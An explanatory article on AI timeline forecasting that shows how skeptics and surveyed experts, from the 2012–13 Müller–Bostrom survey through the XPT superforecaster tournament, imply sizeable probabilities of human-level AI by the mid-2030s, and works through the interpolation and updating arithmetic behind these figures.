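# Near-term probabilities of human-level AI given by skeptics

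## What counts as a skeptic, and how a probability is read off a forecast

Human-level AI matches people at most or all cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this prediction in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Many researchers and experienced forecasters, including some who are well known for their skepticism, think such dates are far too early.

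The probabilities that skeptics give are often not small. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2050, if it comes this century at all. The same answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, which is high for an event this consequential. Ord illustrates the mistake of ignoring such a probability with a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

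A skeptic can consistently forecast a late date for human-level AI and give it a sizeable chance of arriving early. Explaining why requires being precise about what the skeptic doubts and doing a little arithmetic.

### What the doubt is about

People are called "AI skeptics" for doubting any of at least four claims: that human-level AI is near, that large language models (the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals) will lead to it, that it would be dangerous, and that AI companies can be trusted when they talk about it. Many people hold only one of these doubts.

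Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the industry, doubts that AGI is near and that language models will produce it. On the podcast Keen On America, he still took it as obvious that AGI will come eventually. He did not expect it in 2027 and thought it might not arrive by 2050, but he expected it by 2100, probably through a technology that nobody has invented yet. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, ruled out ever reaching human-level intelligence by training on text alone. In a talk that Brown University (2026) wrote up in April, he called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS". His own company has raised over $1 billion to build "world models", systems that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, an essay by a self-described skeptic, describes a similar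 camp of cognitive scientists, including Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, many of whom think AGI is achievable, but not by giving language models more data and computing power.

People who doubt that AI is dangerous may still expect it to reach human level. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of debate in spring 2023 between 11 "AI skeptics" and 11 "AI concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. By the end, the skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, against 20% in the concerned group. Yet both groups expected "powerful AI", which outdoes human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, before 2100, with a median probability of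 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. One skeptic put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when writing about the other group, on the grounds of being concerned about risk too.

As for company claims, the clearest case is Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". Listeners took this as a blow to the AI boom. Karpathy himself, Fortune (2025) reported, called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" next to many public predictions. Ten years counts as pessimism only beside forecasts of one or two. (His views were also moving.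 Rob Wiblin notes that Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" that October, had completely reversed his opinion of them two months later.)

Skeptics give late dates for different reasons. The computer scientist Morris (2026), in *VET*, distinguishes beliefs about technical progress, adoption and impact. On her account, Marcus expects slow progress because he thinks the current method will fail, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton mostly expect people and institutions to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity. Morris thinks both camps underrate the technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out a third reason: someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, and still give late dates because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for human-level AI.

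Most of the people whose forecasts appear in surveys and forecasting tournaments do not describe themselves as skeptics. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at a leading AI venue. Superforecasters qualify by being accurate. Both groups look skeptical relative to AI companies because their median dates are later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND, note that leaders of frontier laboratories put AGI one to four years away, while the median in the researcher survey is 2047.

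### One forecaster, three points

A hypothetical forecaster in 2026 might give human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, 25% by 2040 and 50% by 2055. These are three points on a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall. It need not reach 100%, since the forecaster may think human-level AI might never arrive.

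A quantile is the year in which the curve crosses a given probability. This forecaster's 5% quantile is 2030, the 25% quantile is 2040, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 2055. The years for small probabilities are called the lower quantiles.

A median forecast of 2055 puts half of the probability before 2055, though most readers who saw "2055" in a headline would take it to mean "not for thirty years". A forecaster with that median who gives almost no probability to the years before 2040 would need to put close to 50 percentage points between 2040 and 2055. That takes a rather precise idea of when the breakthrough will come, which skeptics tend to say nobody has. Uncertainty about the date spreads some of the probability to early years and some to very late ones.

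Enthusiasts' forecasts have the same shape. Ord reports the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, held at the time for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and 10% of the probability lay beyond 2050. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038. Ord gave about a 20% chance that it would arrive in the next five years, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 3 to 100 years. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions.

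### Getting a number for a given year

A forecast is easiest to use when it includes an explicit probability. Surveys get one by giving a year and asking for the probability (a fixed-years question) or by giving a probability, such as 10%, and asking for the year (a fixed-probabilities question). Karpathy's "decade" could be a median, a most likely year or an average of gut feelings, so we can't derive a percentage from it.

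Often the year of interest falls between two years for which a forecaster gave probabilities, so the reader has to interpolate. Our forecaster gave 5% by 2030 and 25% by 2040, and a straight line between them gives 15% by 2035. Assuming instead that the risk is the same in every year from 2030 to 2040, given that the event has not happened yet, gives 15.6%. These results are close, but the forecaster's answers don't require either method. A forecaster who expects the decisive advance in the late 2030s could hold 6% for 2035 without contradicting either stated figure. The two stated figures only limit the 2035 probability to between 5% and 25%. An interpolated figure is called an implied probability because it depends on an assumption about the curve that the forecaster never made.

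Grace and colleagues use a more elaborate version. Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail, to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves. Their best-known early figure, a 10% chance by 2027 that machines outperform people at every task, comes from that average. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually misses at least one of the three points slightly. It also eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the event may never happen.

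Conditional forecasts need one more step. The LEAP panelists gave the probability that AGI would come before 2100 and then, supposing that it did, the year. The median expert said 80% to the first question and, on the second, gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying removes the "if":

P(by 2039) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2039, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The same sum gives 40% by 2050, the year in the headline, and 60% by 2065. The probability of AGI implied by these answers therefore reaches 50% after the headline year, around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the two points.

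Multiplying the medians of two questions may not give the panel's median forecast, because the middle answer to each question may come from a different person. Suppose three panelists give 40%, 80% and 95% that AGI ever comes, and 25%, 10% and 60%, in the same order, that it comes by 2039 if it does. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the panelists' own products are 10%, 8% and 57%, with a median of 10%. The one-in-five figure for LEAP is therefore an estimate, and calculating the median exactly would require each expert's answers to both questions.

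Some conditions are easier to miss. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before asking about machines that do every task. The resulting figures are therefore too high for anyone who thinks a major war or a collapse of research is likely.

Bets are also easy to misread. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, have bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage stakes $20,000 that it will, against Marcus's $2,000. At those stakes, Marcus comes out ahead on average if the chance of success is anything below 20/22, or about 91%. The bet therefore implies only that his probability is under 91%. It does not mean that he concedes a one-in-eleven chance, and the two men added a note explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence,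 not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part.

Even professionals can misread a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented a forecast of how many panelists would favor a scenario as if it were the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected the text after readers pointed out the mistake.

### When the years pass and nothing happens

A forecast changes as time goes by, even if the forecaster learns nothing except that the event has not occurred. Write F(t) for the probability of arrival by year t. If year s has passed without the event, the chance by year t becomes

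(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Suppose 2030 ends without human-level AI. Our forecaster's chance by 2040 drops from 25% to 0.20/0.95, or about 21%. The chance by 2055 drops from 50% to about 47%, so the median moves past 2055. If 2040 also ends without human-level AI, the chance by 2055 becomes 0.25/0.75, or about 33%. The median is then even later, but the forecaster's probability for the next fifteen years is higher than the 25% given in 2026 for the period to 2040.

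A receding date can therefore be a symptom of bad faith or bad reasoning, but it doesn't prove either. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years off whenever the question comes up, but warn that their dataset is limited. The formula also accounts only for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet. If AI has improved faster than expected, the whole curve should shift earlier, and that can easily outweigh the effect of the years that passed without AGI.

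### Human-level at what?

In her 2025 essay *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner prefers the vague term "human-level AI" to "AGI" because it makes people ask that question. Forecasters have answered it in very different ways. The table lists the events roughly from strictest to loosest. HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence and FAOL for full automation of labor.

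| Event | Work covered | Standard to meet | Wording from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers, without human help | Grace and colleagues |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers, without human help | Grace and colleagues |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | The best human professionals | Sarma and colleagues |
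| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Powerful AI | Cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | Better than humans | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | Human level or above | Sarma and colleagues |
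| HLMI (older surveys) | Most human professions | A typical human | Sarma and colleagues |

HLMI appears twice in the table, near the top and at the bottom, because two groups of survey researchers used the name for different events. Sarma and colleagues confuse the two in one passage, where they attach the older, looser wording to the 2023 survey, whose respondents had read the strict one. LEAP's definition is also inconsistent, since a footnote to the institute's own write-up describes the event as AI outperforming "top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

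If every system that meets a strict definition also meets a looser one, the looser event must be at least as probable by any given year. So a person can consistently give a 40% chance by 2035 to AI that does most economically valuable work and 5% to AI that does every task, including surgery and plumbing. Survey respondents do not always follow this rule. Grace and colleagues observe that HLMI would seem to bring FAOL with it or very soon after, but the survey's median date for FAOL is decades later than for HLMI.

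Comparing figures across sources is even riskier, because the sources may be forecasting different events. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. LEAP's experts look far more cautious, but some unknown part of the gap arises because Metaculus uses its own four-part test for AGI, which Sarma and colleagues judge easier to pass than many common definitions.

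The meaning of a forecast also depends on which moment it dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both turn out right. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". LEAP asked about a commercially available system, and about the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects the technology in 2036, followed by three years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2039 to the second question.

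## 2012 to 2022: the first one-in-ten dates

Before ChatGPT, giving human-level AI even a 10% chance within twenty years was a bold claim. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the workshop that founded the field, the organizers asked participants for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years", another 41% were "never", and only 7% were 25 years or less. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes a later poll in which Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the AI association AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

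Etzioni's poll is weak evidence of how likely the fellows thought an early arrival was. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 15% chance of arriving within 25 years would truthfully have ticked "more than 25 years". Researchers need to ask cautious people directly what probability they give to an early date.

### The 2012–13 survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, surveyed four groups, 549 people in all, and got 170 responses. They asked about the looser version of HLMI, which covers most human professions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, or ticked "never". The table shows the median years.

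| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

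Müller and Bostrom say that many people at the philosophy conference were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The people at the AGI conferences wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. Yet the two groups' median years for a 10% chance of human-level AI were only one year apart, compared with 8 years apart for a 50% chance and 15 for a 90% chance. The more skeptical group gave an early arrival about the same chance and mostly differed in how long it thought the wait might be.

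The sample may have left out the firmest skeptics, though. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, had given a keynote at the philosophy conference but refused to fill in the questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". To check for this problem, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not responded and pressed them by email. Three answered, and their dates were no later overall than those of their groups. Müller and Bostrom admit that three people are too few to settle the matter, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would presumably have refused again.

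The sample may also be skewed, because the AGI enthusiasts supplied 72 of the 170 responses and only 29 came from what Walsh calls leading experts. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the early surveys for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), trusted only the group of most-cited authors. He thought most participants in the other surveys were not AI scientists, or were enthusiasts, or had not been chosen by any objective standard. But the most-cited group gave 2024 as the date for a 10% chance, only two years later than the whole sample. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of the averages, but this makes little difference to the 10% date, because only two people ticked "never" for a 10% chance, compared with 28 for a 90% chance.

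### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022

In the spring of 2016, researchers including Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 people responded, 21% of those contacted. The survey used the strict version of HLMI, which covers every task. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

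The 50% date was later than Müller and Bostrom's, as one would expect for a stricter event, but the 10% date was still only nine years away, about the same as in the earlier survey. The two 10% dates measure different things. Half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents put their own 10% year at 2022 or earlier. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probability curves, and a confident minority can bring an average up to 10%. If a fifth of the respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2025 and everyone else gave it none, the average would be 10%.

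The forecasts also depended heavily on wording. A subset of respondents, asked about full automation of labor, gave it a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. Asking for the probability by a fixed year also produced later forecasts than asking for the year of a fixed probability, the only method Müller and Bostrom had used. The 50% date was 30 years away for respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 74 years away for those with degrees from North America. Seniority and citation counts did not predict the answers.

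AI Impacts repeated the survey with almost the same questions between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, a 17% response rate. The 10% date was now 2029, and the 50% date was 2060. (AI Impacts first reported the 50% date as 2059, and it moved by a year when Grace and colleagues changed some code and cleaned the data differently.) The big shift toward earlier dates came only with the 2023 survey.

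Some of the four-year delay in the researchers' 10% date should be expected simply because HLMI hadn't arrived by 2022. Straight lines through the points of the 2016 forecast (0% in 2016, 10% in 2025, 50% in 2061) put about 6.7 percentage points of the probability before 2022. If the only news by then is that HLMI hasn't arrived, removing those points and rescaling the rest moves the 10% date to about 2030 and the 50% date to about 2064. The 2022 respondents gave slightly earlier dates, so they had become, if anything, a little more optimistic than the passing of six years would explain, although most of the difference could be noise between the two samples.

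### Karnofsky's "at least 10%"

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, needed a probability to decide how to spend money. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It need not match people at everything. AI that could do the work of most full-time jobs at a similar cost would probably count, and so might AI that greatly sped up science but lacked many other human abilities.

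Karnofsky thought there was no solid basis for any estimate and that trying to make one might be futile. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at a probability of at least 1%, but only fairly confident that it would be at least 10%.

Surveys played a small part in his reasoning. He cited the most-cited authors' median estimate of 2024 for a 10% chance, but suspected that most people answer such surveys off the cuff. He put more weight on long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were trying to list the core problems that AI still had to solve. The list did not look especially long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the views of the people working on the list suggested a probability of 10% or more.

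Karnofsky also considered reasons for a lower probability. AI researchers had made overconfident predictions before, but he found only one clear period when this happened, and it ended in the 1970s. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution calls for strong arguments, but two such changes have happened in the last 10,000 years. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had suggested that advanced AI could be centuries away, but Karnofsky could find no systematic case that it was.

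The weak point is that outsiders couldn't check the evidence he relied on most. The three researchers were friends of his, relatively junior, and not a representative sample, as he acknowledged, and the discussions were mostly undocumented. He did not expect the post to convince many readers. In a later note, Open Philanthropy itself described the view as "very contentious". (Helen Toner's 2025 essay on timelines returns to the post.)

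### Davidson's 8%

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe who knew little more about AI than how long people had been working on it without success. His 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, estimates the chance of AGI by 2036 so that readers can compare it with Karnofsky's estimate. AGI here is a narrower event than Karnofsky's, and means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

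The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year of AI research since 1956 counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If every chance from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at the outset, then after n failures the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance was 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

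That is too high, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the very first year. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within a decade, and ambitious research projects almost never go that fast. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower *first-trial probability*, which we can write as 1/N. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n). Multiply the chances of failure for the next m years, and nearly everything cancels, leaving

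P(AGI within the next m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's best guess for N is 300, so the estimate for 2036 is 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 20%.

The estimate now depends almost entirely on N, which comes from comparisons with other projects. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields have achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Because successes are easier to remember than failures, he adjusts downward to a 25% chance that a serious field reaches such a goal within a century, which corresponds to N = 300. He also considers notable mathematical conjectures, a comparison he finds less relevant, which are solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and would accept any N from 100, which gives an 8.9% chance by 2036, to 1,000, which gives 1.5%.

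The next step is to count research effort instead of years, so that a trial becomes a 1% increase in all the researcher-years that have ever gone into AI. Davidson took the field to be growing by about 11% a year, whereas American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3%. AI therefore had roughly two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field. The 64 past failures become about 164, and the 16 future trials become about 41. The formula then gives 41 / (300 + 164 + 40), or about 8%. Faster growth raises the estimate, but by less than two and a half times, because it also means that more trials have already failed.

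Counting trials by the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems gives 15%. Davidson combines the three approaches, gives some weight to AGI being impossible, and gives less weight to any approach that made the failure to build AGI so far surprising. The result is 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices give anything from 1% to 18%. The same calculation gives only 20% by 2100, so someone can doubt that AGI will come this century and still give it about a one-in-twelve chance by 2036.

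By this calculation, decades of failure are also weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who put the yearly chance at 1 in 300 in 1956 should lower it only to 1 in 364 after 64 years without AGI. Within this framework, anyone whose estimate for 2036 is well below 5% must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

A skeptic can reply that the framework leaves out the best evidence, which is what AI systems can and can't do. Davidson agrees that this is a serious limitation, and says it made the near-term estimates too high because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. In a period of rapid progress, the omission could equally make them too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method with diagrams, though at one point it gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually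 the resulting chance by 2036. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. Nobody can observe a first trial, but the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 years, so N can also be read as a guess about how long the whole project will take, which people can debate sensibly.

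### When a one-in-ten date passes

All of the 10% years in Müller and Bostrom's table have passed, the last in 2024. So has 2025, the 10% year from the 2016 survey. AI could not do most human professions by 2024 or every task by 2025.

If a forecaster's 10% dates are well calibrated, nine out of ten pass without the event, so a single date passing without it is very weak evidence. Suppose you have equal confidence in two forecasters, one who gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2024 and one who gives it 1%. If 2024 ends without HLMI, your confidence in the second should rise from 50% to about 52%, because the first gave this outcome 90% and the second 99%. If HLMI arrives by then, your confidence in the first should rise to about 91%.

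The four groups and the 2016 survey give five dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI. Even if the dates were independent, the chance of all five passing without human-level AI would be 59% (0.9^5), so that outcome wouldn't be surprising. It would take 29 independent dates in a row to bring the chance below 5%.

But the dates are not independent, because they concern almost the same event. If even the loose kind of HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2025, all five dates were bound to pass without HLMI. Linear interpolation between the most-cited authors' 10% and 50% years gives about an 11.5% chance of the loose kind by 2025. On that forecast, the chance that all five dates would pass without HLMI was about 88%, hardly different from the chance for one.

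The forecasts also share people and methods. Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both. AI Impacts reused most of its 2016 questions in 2022 and included some of the earlier respondents. Karnofsky drew on Müller and Bostrom's survey, and Davidson worked for the organization Karnofsky ran. When such forecasts agree, they may share the same mistake, which more respondents will not fix.

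In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and translating languages. The combined forecasts gave 20 of them at least an even chance within ten years, and those deadlines have now passed too. These 20 forecasts are a better test for bias than the single 10% forecast about HLMI, because they cover different tasks and each gave at least even odds.

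## 2022 and 2023: superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The early surveys mostly polled people who worked on AI, and Karnofsky and Davidson belonged to an organization that already took the subject seriously. Superforecasters earned their name mainly by answering questions about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 of them for a four-month tournament about threats to humanity, which included questions about when AGI would arrive. Hadshar writes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that no superforecasters had given AI timelines under a system of rewards before. They were far more cautious than the survey respondents, giving only a 1% chance of AGI by 2030.

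### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Over four stages of individual and team work, participants made forecasts, gave their reasons and revised both after discussion.

The organizers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2050, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. These incentives gave participants more reason to think hard than a survey does, but someone can be excellent at predicting colleagues' opinions about AGI while sharing all of their mistakes.

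The debate was less thorough than the tournament's design suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. In the comments under the announcement, one participant described spending about 90 minutes on a single opening forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and by then having forgotten most of the details. Another kept wanting to set up calls, because comment threads seemed too weak a format for such complicated subjects. Other commenters reported that 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. So the experts' earlier dates may partly reflect who agreed to take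 part.

Forecasts closed on October 31, 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirty days later.

### The answers

One question asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, who had co-written the 2012–13 survey, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. This leaves the definition to one philosopher's judgment. A second question asked for the date of "advanced AI", meaning the first unified system that its makers had trained, tested and made publicly known, and that could do all of the following:

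1. reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human by conversation;
2. answer questions well across diverse fields of expertise;
3. do well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

The table gives the median answer in each group.

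| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| *People answering* | *27–32* | *12–15* | *5* |
| Advanced AI, 5% chance by | 2035 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Advanced AI, 50% chance by | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 95% chance by | 2120 | 2097 | 2100 |
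| *People answering* | *32–34* | *23–24* | *9* |

The AI experts' 9% for 2030 is the median of five people's answers, so it is very weak evidence about AI experts in general. The spread of their answers to the Bostrom question tripled during the tournament, a change that one or two people can easily cause in such a small group. The superforecasters' spread shrank by 42%. Some participants' forecasts were far from any of these medians. One team's notes include an argument for a 55% chance by 2030 and 100% by 2050.

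Hadshar places the advanced AI test between two Metaculus tests of the time in difficulty. Metaculus users gave the easier one, "weak AGI", even odds by 2028. They gave the harder one, which also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, even odds by 2040. The superforecasters' median date for the advanced AI test was 2060, twenty years later than the Metaculus date for the harder test.

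Not all forecasters with good records give such late dates. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group that has done very well in prediction contests, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. Unlike the XPT forecasters, Samotsvety had seen ChatGPT. The superforecasters' records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years, and even on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, they did only about as well overall as the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

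### From 2030 and 2050 to the mid-2030s

The Bostrom question skips from 2030 to 2050, so a figure for the mid-2030s requires interpolation. Suppose again that the yearly chance is constant between the two dates. The superforecasters left a 99% chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 and a 79.5% chance of none by the end of 2050. The probability of AGI within *k* years after 2030 is then

P(by 2030 + k) = 1 − 0.99 × (0.795 / 0.99)^(k/20)

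This gives about 3% by late 2032, ten years after the forecasts closed, and about 7% by the end of 2036. The same calculation gives 18% by 2036 for all the experts together.

Assuming a constant yearly chance from 2030 to 2050 probably makes the superforecasters' figure for 2036 too high. Their answers imply an average chance of about 0.12% a year until 2030, 1.1% a year from then until 2050, and 2.3% a year from 2050 to 2100. If the chance rises from one period to the next, it presumably also rises within each period, which moves some of the probability from the early 2030s to the 2040s. For example, if the yearly chance rises in a straight line from 0.12% in 2030 to about 2.1% in 2050, the total by 2050 is still 20.5%, but the figure for 2036 falls from 7% to 3.4%. A yearly chance that fell after 2030 would instead raise the 2036 figure. Someone might expect such a fall if they think the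 current burst of investment will either produce AGI soon or run out of money.

The advanced AI question offers a rough check on the constant-chance method, which gives Bostrom's AGI a 6.3% chance by 2035. The superforecasters themselves gave advanced AI a 5% chance by that year. The figures are close, but the superforecasters seem to have considered advanced AI easier than Bostrom's AGI, because they gave it a 50% chance by 2060, when the interpolated chance for Bostrom's AGI is only about 37%. If so, Bostrom's AGI should have had less than a 5% chance by 2035. The check isn't strict, because slightly different people answered the two questions and a system could meet either standard without meeting the other. One team pointed out that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly the four skills on the list, so the test might not be passed until a much more capable system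 did so as a by-product.

The median superforecaster in 2022 probably gave AGI roughly a 3 to 7% chance of arriving by the mid-2030s, which is below Karnofsky's 10% by 2036 and slightly below Davidson's 8%. So the progress they had seen by October 2022 does not seem to have moved superforecasters above an estimate based mostly on how long the field had existed.

### The survey after the tournament

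In a closing survey sent between November 2022 and February 2023, the organizers asked participants directly for the probability of AGI by 2070. In this survey, AGI meant either cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labor or AI that had transformed the world as profoundly as such systems would. The median answer was 13% among 78 superforecasters and 25% among 59 experts.

This is hard to reconcile with the tournament, in which the superforecasters had given Bostrom's AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050. If the yearly chance were constant from 2050 to 2100, their answers for those two years would imply about 50% by 2070.

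Wording could explain part of the gap. Bostrom might recognize AGI in a system that was too expensive to replace workers or could not do manual labor, while "fully substitutable for human labor" suggests a world in which employers no longer need people. The survey also offered no rewards for accuracy, and respondents did not discuss their answers with a team, but it isn't obvious why less effort would produce a lower number. ChatGPT came out while the survey was open, but it would presumably have raised estimates.

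Differences in who answered each question may best explain the gap between the two results. Only about 30 of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had answered the Bostrom question. Hadshar reports that about 26% of the superforecasters in the survey, or roughly 20 people, gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070. A median of 50% among the 30 would require only about 15 of them to have given AGI those odds. So both results could be accurate if the superforecasters who skipped the Bostrom question were much more skeptical about AGI than those who answered it. Comparing each person's two answers would test this.

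Some of the survey answers are inconsistent. Respondents gave the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as world economic output exceeding its previous annual record by more than 15% in a single year. They also gave the chance of growth that fast by 2100, which has to be at least as high because the event is the same and the period is longer. Yet the superforecasters' medians were 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, and the experts' were 16% and 10%. If every respondent had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the medians would have come out in that order too, so some people must have contradicted themselves, perhaps because the words "transformative AI" brought to mind something more likely than the growth rate that defined it.

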